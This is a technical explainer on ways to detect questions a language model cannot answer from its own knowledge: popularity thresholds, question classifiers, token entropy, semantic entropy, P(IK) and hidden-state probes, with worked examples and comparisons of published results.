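PopQA tests the rule with 14,282 questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question follows one of 16 templates, such as "Who was the director of [film]?", and each template covers one relation between a subject and an answer. A subject's popularity is measured by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. GPT-3 davinci-003, one of the strongest models of the time, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered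 15% of those correctly, so extra size helped mainly with popular subjects.

The rule retrieves documents if p < τ, where p is the subject's page views and τ is the threshold for that relation. For any candidate τ, the accuracy of the whole system on n questions is

A(τ) = (questions with p < τ answered correctly with retrieval + questions with p ≥ τ answered correctly without it) / n.

For each relation, Mallen and colleagues chose the threshold τ with the highest accuracy A(τ) on 75% of PopQA, then tested these thresholds on the other 25%. The best combination reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any system that treated every question alike. The rule also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3.

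A threshold chosen in this way does not mark the line between known and unknown. The results for GPT-3 with one search system show why:

| | Correct with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

GPT-3 lacked the answer to 66% of the questions, but retrieval changed the result, for better or worse, for only 27%. The other 73% have the same result at every threshold, so they don't affect which one is chosen. A better search system would change the chosen threshold even if the model stayed the same. Someone who wants to pass unknown questions to a person instead of a search engine would need to tune the threshold again.

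### A separate threshold for each kind of question

The relations need separate thresholds because popularity affects accuracy much more for some than for others. Models are clearly better at naming a film's director when the film is famous. When the question asks what country a place is in, accuracy is high at every level of popularity, probably because models can guess the country from the place's name.

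This tuning makes the rule harder to use on new kinds of question. Setting the 16 thresholds takes about 10,700 labelled questions, or nearly 670 per relation on average, and none of the thresholds applies to a question about the mayor of Dayton. The test questions all came from the same 16 relations, so the 46.5% is evidence only about new subjects within those relations.

The relationship between popularity and accuracy can differ between datasets, even for the same type of question. Accuracy on questions about capitals rises with a place's popularity on PopQA, but on EntityQuestions, an older dataset, it is high for both the least and the most popular places. Many of the obscure places in EntityQuestions have names that contain the answer, such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille.

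Real questions also come without labels for their subject or relation. In PopQA, "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the capital of South Dakota, but the search system found a basketball player called Pierre. A popularity lookup could make the same mistake. Mallen and colleagues avoided it because PopQA links each question to the right Wikidata entry, so their results don't include this source of error, which a deployed system would have.

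### A popular film with an uncredited producer

PopQA also includes a question about who produced *The Cocoanuts*, a 1929 film starring the Marx Brothers. The answer is Walter Wanger, who was uncredited. GPT-3 answered Florenz Ziegfeld, a famous Broadway producer, and was right only when given a passage from Wikipedia.

Suppose that the film's article gets 6,000 views a month and that the threshold for producers is 4,000 (both figures are invented). The rule then works as follows:

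1. It identifies the subject as *The Cocoanuts* and the relation as "producer".
2. It finds 6,000 page views, which is above the threshold.
3. It skips retrieval, and the user sees "Florenz Ziegfeld".

Raising the threshold to 7,000 would catch this error, but it would also trigger retrieval for every other film with between 4,000 and 7,000 views, including those with well-known producers. If two films have the same number of views and the model can correctly name the producer of only one, no threshold can separate them.

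How often the subject and the answer appear together matters more. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, includes a count of passages that mention both. This count tracked accuracy on PopQA more closely than page views did. But computing it requires the right answer, so a detector given only the question cannot use it.

Ziegfeld is also a typical wrong answer. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. When ChatGPT was wrong, it named a more popular person or place than the right one about 40–70% of the time.

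### How well popularity predicts knowledge

A subject's popularity is more useful for identifying what a model doesn't know than for confirming what it does. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the subjects of 12,293 facts into three groups by page views. Llama-3-8B got 5% of the facts right in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. A rule that rejects answers about the least popular subjects will rarely be wrong, but one that accepts answers about the most popular will let through a wrong answer almost half the time.

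Ni and colleagues found that the popularity of a question's subject alone correctly predicted whether an answer was right 64.5% of the time on average across six models, using the best threshold. For questions about basketball players, this fell to 55.0%. Predictions based on the model's own probability for its answer were correct 77.1% of the time. Adding popularity raised this to 77.9%, so it contributed very little information beyond the probability.

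The relationship also varies between newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared models' knowledge of 600 entities in three popularity groups. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall of facts rose from 0.24 to 0.39, but its precision barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.79. Popularity therefore helped predict how much GPT-5.4 could recall, but was little help in predicting whether a given statement was wrong. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 in all three groups, so a popularity threshold would be little use for predicting how much it could recall.

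These studies measure popularity in different ways. *Beyond Questions* counts an entity's entries in Wikidata, and Ni and colleagues count the language editions of Wikipedia that cover it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) counts how many verified facts point to an entity, and finds a correlation of only about 0.25 between this count and page views. A threshold tuned on one measure is therefore of little use with another. Page views can also mislead because they reflect current interest. Someone who became famous last month may have millions of views but hardly appear in the model's training text, so a rule based on page views would wrongly predict that the model knows about them.

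### Dates, recency words and question types

Other rules look for signs in the question itself. One compares any year it mentions with the model's training cut-off, the date after which the model has seen no text. Others search for words such as "latest", flag certain types of question, or count the reasoning steps that an answer needs. Each raises false alarms and misses other questions entirely:

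| What the rule flags | A false alarm | A likely miss |
|---|---|---|
| A year after the cut-off | "Which city will host the 2028 Summer Olympics?" | "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" |
| Words such as "latest" | "What is the latest date on which Easter can fall?" | "How many people live in Lagos?" |
| Questions that ask for a number | "How many sides does a hexagon have?" | "Who was mayor of Dayton, Ohio, in 1931?" |
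| More than one reasoning step | "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" | "Who produced *The Cocoanuts*?" |

The first two rules only cover facts that appeared or changed after the model was trained. They are sensible for that purpose and take little compute, though a classifier trained on the wording of questions can often pick up subtler signs that a question is about recent events. Neither rule helps with older facts that the model never learned.

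A question's type helps predict whether a model knows the answer, because models are better at some types than others. But a rule that uses only the type makes the same prediction for every question of that type.

Counting steps has become less useful as models reason at greater length. In *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) note that reasoning models can write 12,000–25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering, and may need a fact midway that nobody could have anticipated from the question. Their system checks for gaps after each step. On MuSiQue, a set of two-to-four-step questions, it scored an F1 of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question, compared with 65.4% and 3.4 searches for IRCoT, an older method that searches at regular intervals. This is good evidence for checking during the reasoning, though the comparison is not with a question-only detector.

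Rare words in a question did little to predict how much retrieval would help in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026). Three standard measures of how distinctive a question's words are had correlations of −0.08 to 0.14 with the improvement from retrieval. A trained predictor that read both the question and the retrieved passages reached 0.12 to 0.50, and one that also used the model's internal state reached 0.35 to 0.61. Part of the difference arises because the improvement depends on whether the search finds a good passage, which nobody can tell from the question alone.

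### Training a classifier on the question

A trained classifier can combine many weak signs without anyone having to list them. In the best-known example, *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) by Jeong, Baek and colleagues, a small language model reads the question and chooses between no retrieval, one search and several searches. They generated the training labels automatically, partly from which strategies had produced the right answer and partly from whether the question came from a dataset of simple or multi-step questions. The dataset-based labels may teach the classifier to recognise a dataset's style, which doesn't help it distinguish between questions within that dataset.

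Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, made one of the few direct comparisons between a popularity rule and a trained decision. They first had Llama-2 7B answer questions from an existing dataset without help. They then trained it to give the answer where it had been right and to output a special marker, requesting documents, where it had been wrong. They did this once with Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and once with SQuAD, a set of questions written about Wikipedia passages. The test used a quarter of PopQA:

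| Method | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity threshold | 99.86% | 36.81% |
| Trained on Natural Questions | 87.22% | 35.30% |
| Trained on SQuAD | 83.99% | 37.29% |

The best popularity threshold was 707,000 page views, so high that the rule retrieved documents for almost every question, and the comparison is in effect between a trained decision and always retrieving. The trained versions skipped 13–16% of the searches, with accuracy slightly lower in one case and slightly higher in the other. They were not trained on PopQA, whereas the threshold was tuned on the rest of it. However, Labruna and colleagues appear to have used one threshold for all relations, which puts the rule at a disadvantage.

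The version trained on Natural Questions learned something about its own knowledge. On all of PopQA, it answered 62% of the questions it chose to answer directly correctly. Of the questions for which it requested documents, a similar model without documents answered only 15% correctly. But it also requested documents for roughly half of the questions the model could have answered alone. This detector also has an advantage over a separate text classifier because it is a version of the model whose knowledge it judges.

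### Adaptive-RAG against the model's own uncertainty

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, ran the broadest comparison. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they tested eight recent retrieval systems, including Adaptive-RAG, and 27 established measures of a model's uncertainty on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA need one fact, while those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue need several.

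The table compares Adaptive-RAG (first number) with mean entropy (second number), which averages the model's uncertainty about each next token as it generates an answer. AUROC measures how well each method predicts whether the model would answer correctly without documents.

| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy of the system | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.54 / 0.62 | 49.6% / 49.8% | 0.98 / 0.88 |
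| SQuAD | 0.58 / 0.74 | 28.6% / 31.4% | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 / 0.72 | 62.8% / 65.0% | 0.54 / 0.30 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.71 / 0.68 | 45.4% / 37.8% | 2.64 / 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 / 0.70 | 41.4% / 41.0% | 2.34 / 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 0.64 / 0.64 | 14.0% / 10.0% | 3.63 / 1.00 |

The question-only classifier performed close to chance on simple questions. It did better on multi-step questions, where the wording partly indicates how much work the answer takes.

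Adaptive-RAG's higher accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue seems to come from searching several times rather than from its classifier's choice of when to search. IRCoT, which searches repeatedly for every question, got the same 45.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13.8% on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the classifier reduced the average number of searches from 4.38 to 2.64.

The uncertainty measures never needed more than one search and about two runs of the model per question. Some of the recent systems needed far more. Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages or models, made 7–10 searches and ran the model 28–80 times per question, and was usually no more accurate than methods that used much less computation.

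### Features from outside the model

An uncertainty measure still requires the model to produce an answer first. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, a study from an overlapping team, tried to avoid this cost. They trained classifiers on 27 features in seven groups:

- Graph: how many Wikidata facts involve each entity in the question.
- Popularity: the entities' Wikipedia page views.
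- Frequency: how often the entities, and the question's rarest phrase, occur in a large text collection.
- Knowledgability: a score for each entity, computed in advance, of how confident the model is in its knowledge.
- Question type: the probabilities of nine types, such as counting, comparison and yes/no.
- Question complexity: whether the answer takes one step or several.
- Context relevance: how relevant the retrieved passages seem, and how long they are.

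Two of these groups don't quite fit the study's title or this kind of detector. The knowledgability scores come from the language model itself, and context relevance requires running a search before deciding whether to use the results.

Marina and colleagues used the same model and datasets as Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The next table shows the accuracy of popularity features and of an uncertainty measure based on how much several sampled answers agree. The share of questions that triggered a search is in brackets. The perfect detector triggers a search exactly when the model's unaided answer is wrong.

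| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Popularity | Agreement of samples | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.8% (92%) | 51.2% (81%) | 60.8% (55%) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% (100%) | 31.4% (100%) | 36.0% (82%) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% (15%) | 64.0% (26%) | 73.6% (36%) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% (84%) | 38.4% (98%) | 50.0% (68%) |
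| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% (94%) | 41.0% (91%) | 46.0% (71%) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% (96%) | 10.2% (99%) | 16.4% (89%) |

(The 100% for agreement on SQuAD is from Moskvoretskii and colleagues. Marina and colleagues give 10%, which can't be right, because searching for a tenth of the questions could not raise accuracy from 17.6% to 31.4%.)

Marina and colleagues conclude that external features match uncertainty measures with much less computation. The results support this, but mainly because neither approach achieved much. Popularity never beat the better of the two fixed policies by more than 0.2 points, or one question in 500. Agreement between samples beat it by at most 1.6 points, or eight questions. The perfect detector would have gained 5 to 13 points. The popularity classifier mostly learned which fixed policy suited each dataset. It triggered a search for nearly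 every SQuAD question and for few TriviaQA ones. The complexity feature did the same, triggering a search for every question in Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA.

On Natural Questions, the popularity method used about a third less computation than the uncertainty measure that needed the least, and about five-sixths less than measuring agreement between samples. But always retrieving takes only one run of the model, as the popularity method does, so compared with that policy the method saved only 8% of the searches.

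Marina and colleagues also report that external features do better than uncertainty on complex questions. Their evidence comes from MuSiQue, where all the external features together reached 12.2%, against 10.6% for the best uncertainty measure. The difference is again eight questions. The combination also includes context relevance, so it searched every time.

The most useful features depended on the difficulty of the questions. When a classifier could use both external features and uncertainty measures, the top five features on TriviaQA were all uncertainty measures. On MuSiQue, question type and context relevance became more important. Combining the two kinds of feature did not improve on the best external features alone, probably because they overlap. On simple questions, for example, the model's uncertainty was strongly correlated with the number of Wikidata facts about the entities in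 the question.

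## Reading the model's own signals

The numbers a model computes while processing a question are specific to that model, unlike the question's wording. Some of these numbers work as a detector once someone sets a threshold, but hidden states need a trained probe.

### Token probability and entropy

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If p_t is the probability of the token it chose at step t, the probability of an answer with T tokens is

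P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

This number is a poor detector as it stands, because every extra token lowers it and rare words lower it further. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, the early open model OPT-6.7B assigned a probability of 2.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ to "Humans don't need water" and 6.64 × 10⁻¹⁶ to "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The false sentence was about 400,000 times more probable than the true one.

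Detectors usually correct for length by taking a geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T).

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its confidence is √0.36 = 0.6. Perplexity is the inverse of confidence, here about 1.67. The rule flags every answer whose confidence is below the threshold.

Averaging over tokens can hide the model's uncertainty about the one that matters. Suppose a model writes a year as a single token with a probability of 0.2. If the year is the whole answer, the confidence is 0.2. If the year ends a twelve-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.83, although the model is no more certain of the year.

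Entropy also takes into account the tokens the model did not choose. At step t it is

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If fifty alternatives have 0.01 each, it is 2.65. The token's probability is the same in both cases, but in the second the model is much less certain about what the alternative would be. Mean entropy is the average of H_t over the answer.

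Both measures need almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities when it writes an answer. However, they mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to word it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model may split its probability between these two answers even when it has no uncertainty about who the president was.

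### Disagreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by comparing meanings. The detector samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, usually by having a second model check whether each answer implies the other. In the simplest version, if q_c is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ_c q_c log q_c.

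Suppose a model answers the question about the mayor of Dayton five times. Three answers give one name in slightly different forms, and the other two each give a different name. Grouping the answers by name gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers gave the same name and 1.61 if each gave a different one. Without the grouping, five differently worded versions of the same name would also score 1.61.

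This version requires five answers instead of one, plus up to ten comparisons between pairs of answers. But it needs only the text of the answers, so it works on any model.

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses errors the model repeats consistently. If a model wrongly names Florenz Ziegfeld as the producer of *The Cocoanuts* every time, the semantic entropy is 0 and the detector classifies the answer as known. Drawing more samples doesn't help in such cases.

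Another option is to ask the model about its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its proposed answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of "(A)" as a score called P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50%, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold. Worked examples improved the scores, and showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped on questions with short answers. With these additions, answers that their largest model (52 billion parameters) scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. The check needs one more short run of the model, or several more if it includes sampled answers.

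### How to build a probe

All the signals so far require the model to answer first. A probe can make its prediction as soon as the model has processed the question. The steps are:

1. Collect questions and label each one known or unknown by grading the model's sampled answers.
2. Run the model on each question and record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Each position in the text receives information only from earlier positions, so this is the first hidden state that can reflect the whole prompt.
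3. Choose a layer. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has about 30 layers, and each produces its own hidden state for every token.
4. Fit a classifier to the hidden states from that layer.
5. Test it on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Engineers usually choose a layer by cross-validation. For each layer, they divide the training questions into five parts, train a probe on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat this until each part has been used for scoring once. They pick the layer with the best average score. Choosing the layer by its score on the test questions would inflate the result, because the best of 30 noisy scores is usually partly luck.

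The simplest classifier for step 4 takes the difference between the two class averages. Suppose each hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average was (1, 3) for known questions and (3, 1) for unknown ones.

- The direction from known to unknown is w = (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2).
- The midpoint between the averages is m = (2, 2).
- The score of a new hidden state h is w · (h − m), and a positive score means unknown.

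For a new question with h = (3, 2), the difference from the midpoint is (1, 0). The score is 2 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = +2, so the probe labels the question unknown. A question with h = (2, 3) would score −2 and count as known.

Logistic regression instead learns its weights w and an offset b by fitting the probability

P(unknown) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

to the labels. This lets it give less weight to numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, such as the topic of the question. In the example, suppose that within each class the second number has nine times the variance of the first and the two are uncorrelated. A classifier that divides each weight by the variance would use (2, −0.22) instead of (2, −2). For h = (2.5, 3.5), the difference of averages gives 1 − 3 = −2, or known. The adjusted weights give 1 − 0.33 = +0.67, or unknown.

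### How much these choices matter

Adjusting for variance and correlation, as in the example, makes a large difference with real hidden states. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared classifiers on three models and three datasets. The difference of averages reached a mean AUROC of 0.834, a method that makes this adjustment reached 0.920, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952. This suggests that the adjustment explains most of the gap between the difference of averages and logistic regression.

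The choice of layer mattered less. The best layer was 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. Always using the middle layer gave 0.941, and averaging the probes from the five best layers gave 0.954. Scoring every layer and training the five probes took about 35 seconds.

These AUROCs are much higher than we should expect from a detector of questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Lee and colleagues used a controlled setting with ready-made factual and hallucinated examples, and took the hidden state at the end of each. Their results are more useful for choosing a classifier than for estimating how well it will detect missing knowledge.

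Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input to a probe on seven datasets. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, more elaborate inputs did not consistently beat plain hidden states or simple measures of attention (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token). One of the strongest inputs was the share of attention going to the prompt rather than to the answer so far. Adding token probabilities to the hidden states reliably helped, so the two carry partly different information.

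On Qwen-3-8B, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved results for the weaker inputs but added little for hidden states. The linear probes reached most of their performance with 128–256 labelled examples and improved only modestly after that. At ten sampled answers per question, labelling 256 questions requires generating 2,560 short answers, which is manageable for most teams. However, these probes used hidden states from the generated answer, and a probe on the last prompt token may need more labels.

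### Probes before the answer and confidence after it

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the model's confidence on 500 trivia questions. They trained logistic regressions on hidden states at the last prompt token and the next four positions to predict whether the answer would be correct. The table shows the AUROC of the best probe at any of the five positions.

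| Model | Parameters | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

(The abstract gives the gap for Pythia-6.9B as 0.157, but the two scores differ by 0.101.)

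The confidence rule outperformed the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the table shows the probe at its best position, which was sometimes after the answer had begun. At the last prompt token, the probe scored 0.663 on Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 on Qwen2.5-7B. Both scores were higher than those four tokens later, but neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing seven models.

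This is some evidence that a probe is not worth training if the system will generate an answer anyway, but it is limited because the models are old or small and there were only 500 questions. Roy and colleagues also graded by exact match, which, like ROUGE, can mark a correct answer wrong for extra words. In Wagner's tests, neither confidence nor the hidden state was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe's clearer advantage is that a system can use it to decide whether to search or pass the question on before generating an answer.

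Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. They used the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, at six strengths in each of the seven models, but no wrong answer became right. Pushing a hidden state towards "known" cannot supply a fact the model never learned, so this result doesn't count against the probe as a detector.

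### P(IK)

The best-known early estimator of this kind is P(IK), for "probability that I know", which Kadavath and colleagues trained in 2022. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the estimator learned the success rate instead of a single label for each question. They added a new output at the last token of the prompt and trained the whole model along with it, so P(IK) is a trained estimator but not a probe on a fixed model.

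They first trained P(IK) only on trivia and tested it on other tasks, then trained it on four tasks together. Neither training set included GSM8K. The scores are AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
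| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia version ranked arithmetic problems very well, but was only slightly better than chance on LAMBADA. Its probabilities on LAMBADA were worse than its ranking, because it gave nearly every question a low probability. Its Brier score there, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.431. Giving every question a probability of 0.5 would have scored no worse than 0.25.

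P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model learned. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained separate estimators for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. They then looked at the questions that only one of the two got right.

| | Only A was right (650 questions) | Only B was right (826 questions) |
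|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each estimator gave higher scores to the questions its own model could answer, but only by about six percentage points. In a second test, both models were trained to predict which questions A could answer. Starting from A gave an AUROC of 0.8633 and starting from B gave 0.8631. For predicting which questions B could answer, starting from B worked somewhat better than starting from A (0.872 against 0.846). P(IK) therefore seems to have learned mostly how difficult a question is, which a text classifier might also learn from the wording.

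Unlike a popularity cut-off, P(IK) can respond to information in the prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when the prompt also included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had not included any such articles.

### Classifying statements as true or false

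Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a false statement can be detected from a model's hidden state. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to predict from it whether the sentence was true.

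To test transfer, Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Using the best layer of each language model, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. The same kind of classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, reached only 54%. Results on Llama 2 ranged from 92% for cities to 69% for elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models had seen less text about the elements. If so, missing knowledge caused some of the errors, since a model that hasn't learned an element's atomic number has little basis for representing a wrong one as false.

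The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. With the best layer, it reached only 64% accuracy, though its AUROC was 0.76. The main problem was that, at the usual threshold of 0.5, it labeled too many sentences as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

A classifier of true statements can catch a wrong answer after the model has written it, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model knows the answer. A lucky guess is true, and a cautious answer may be neither true nor false. Azaria and Mitchell acknowledge that detecting whether the model is sure may be more useful in practice.

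### Features for known entities

Later researchers looked for the parts of the hidden state that carry this information. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call a direction a feature if it becomes active on a recognisable kind of input.

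Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by the share of unknown entities that activated it minus the share of known ones, and did the reverse to find features for known entities. To find features that worked for all four types, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types.

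The best "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film *20 Angry Men*, while the best "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. The clearest features were in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

These features also affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost all of them. When they removed that feature's direction from the model, it declined far fewer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions with a list of phrases, so these figures share the weaknesses of phrase lists.

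Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" circuit is active by default and leads the model to decline. When the prompt names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. Claude normally declined to answer about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but when the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

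The mechanism can also fail without interference. If Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the "known entities" feature may still suppress the default, and Claude then makes up an answer. A detector based on this feature would miss the same cases. Like a popularity cut-off, it can't separate the facts a model knows about *The Cocoanuts* from those it doesn't.

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether simple probes could separate real entities from invented ones. They used Pythia models because the training text is public, so they could count how often a sample of the names appeared in it. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name at most twice. Probes on the last token of the name reached an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion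 parameters, and worked best just before the middle layer.

The models still tended to complete sentences about invented people with specific details, such as a named birthplace, even when a vaguer phrase would have been correct. The hidden state differed between real and invented names, but this did little to make the answers more cautious.

### Impossible questions that models answer anyway

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found the same gap for maths and code questions that are unanswerable because they break a formal rule. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, but a model may answer 0. The Python expression (1).startswith("1") causes an error because numbers have no such function, but a model may answer "True".

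Their detector uses a single direction, computed from the hidden states before the model answers. They first removed the 100 directions along which answerable questions varied most, which mainly reflect features such as topic and format. They then took the difference between the average hidden states for impossible and answerable questions. Across 11 models and two datasets (22 combinations), the mean AUROC was 0.939, ranging from 0.841 to 0.993. Without the first step, the mean was 0.907.

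The models nevertheless often answered as if the questions were valid. Du and Hu examined responses to 50 impossible questions for each of four models and both datasets. Essentially none was a plain refusal, though some pointed out the problem. One possible explanation is that the models' safety training does not use this signal. The direction for impossible questions was almost perpendicular to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, with a mean cosine of 0.087 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

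Steering gave further evidence that the signal can affect behaviour. Adding the direction made Mistral-7B treat more valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer more of the impossible questions it had previously flagged. These changes were 33–44 percentage points larger than with a random direction. Results in the other three models were less consistent.

This detector covers only questions that break a formal rule. When Du and Hu tried steering on questions whose answer was missing from a passage, the effect was weaker or too rare to measure. The 0.939 result therefore doesn't indicate how well the detector would identify facts that a model lacks.

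### Access to hidden states

Engineers who run an open model on their own computers can record its hidden states at any layer. Public interfaces to closed models usually return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Customers can still compare sampled answers or ask the model to check its answer. If the interface returns the probability of each chosen token, they can also calculate confidence, but calculating exact entropy requires the probability of every possible token.

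Another option is to run the question through an open model and train a probe on that model's hidden states. The P(IK) experiment with two 12-billion-parameter models suggests that this could work fairly well. An estimator built from one model predicted what the other knew almost as well as the other's own estimator did. But the two models had the same design and were trained on partly overlapping text. A probe on a substitute model is also most likely to be wrong where the substitute and the original model know different things.

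## Checking what a probe adds to the wording of the question

The hidden state at the last prompt token can reflect everything in the question, including its topic, length and any year it mentions. A probe with high accuracy may therefore have learned only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, and a much simpler classifier could learn that from the text. To measure what the hidden states add, researchers need to compare the probe with a classifier given only the text.

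### How wording gives the label away

Suppose a model answers 90% of science questions correctly but only 20% of history questions. On 100 questions of each kind, a classifier that labels all science questions known and all history questions unknown is right 90 + 80 = 170 times out of 200, or 85%. Its AUROC is also 0.85. But within either subject, it can't separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

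Real datasets have similar patterns. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) found in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that Llama-3-8B's accuracy was close to 0 or 1 in many domains of ParaRel, a set of factual questions. The form of a question also affects accuracy, since random guessing gets half of all two-choice questions right and almost no open ones.

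Incomplete answer keys are harder to notice. One dataset lists physics as the only field of Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician, so "mathematics" would count as wrong. If many questions about people's fields have this problem, a probe can score well by predicting "wrong" for all of them, whether or not the model's answers are correct.

### How to build a text-only control

The most detailed example comes from Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei fitted four logistic regressions on the same labels and the same five-fold splits as the probe. They used:

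- the question's words and word pairs, with more weight on those that are rare in other questions (a scheme called TF-IDF)
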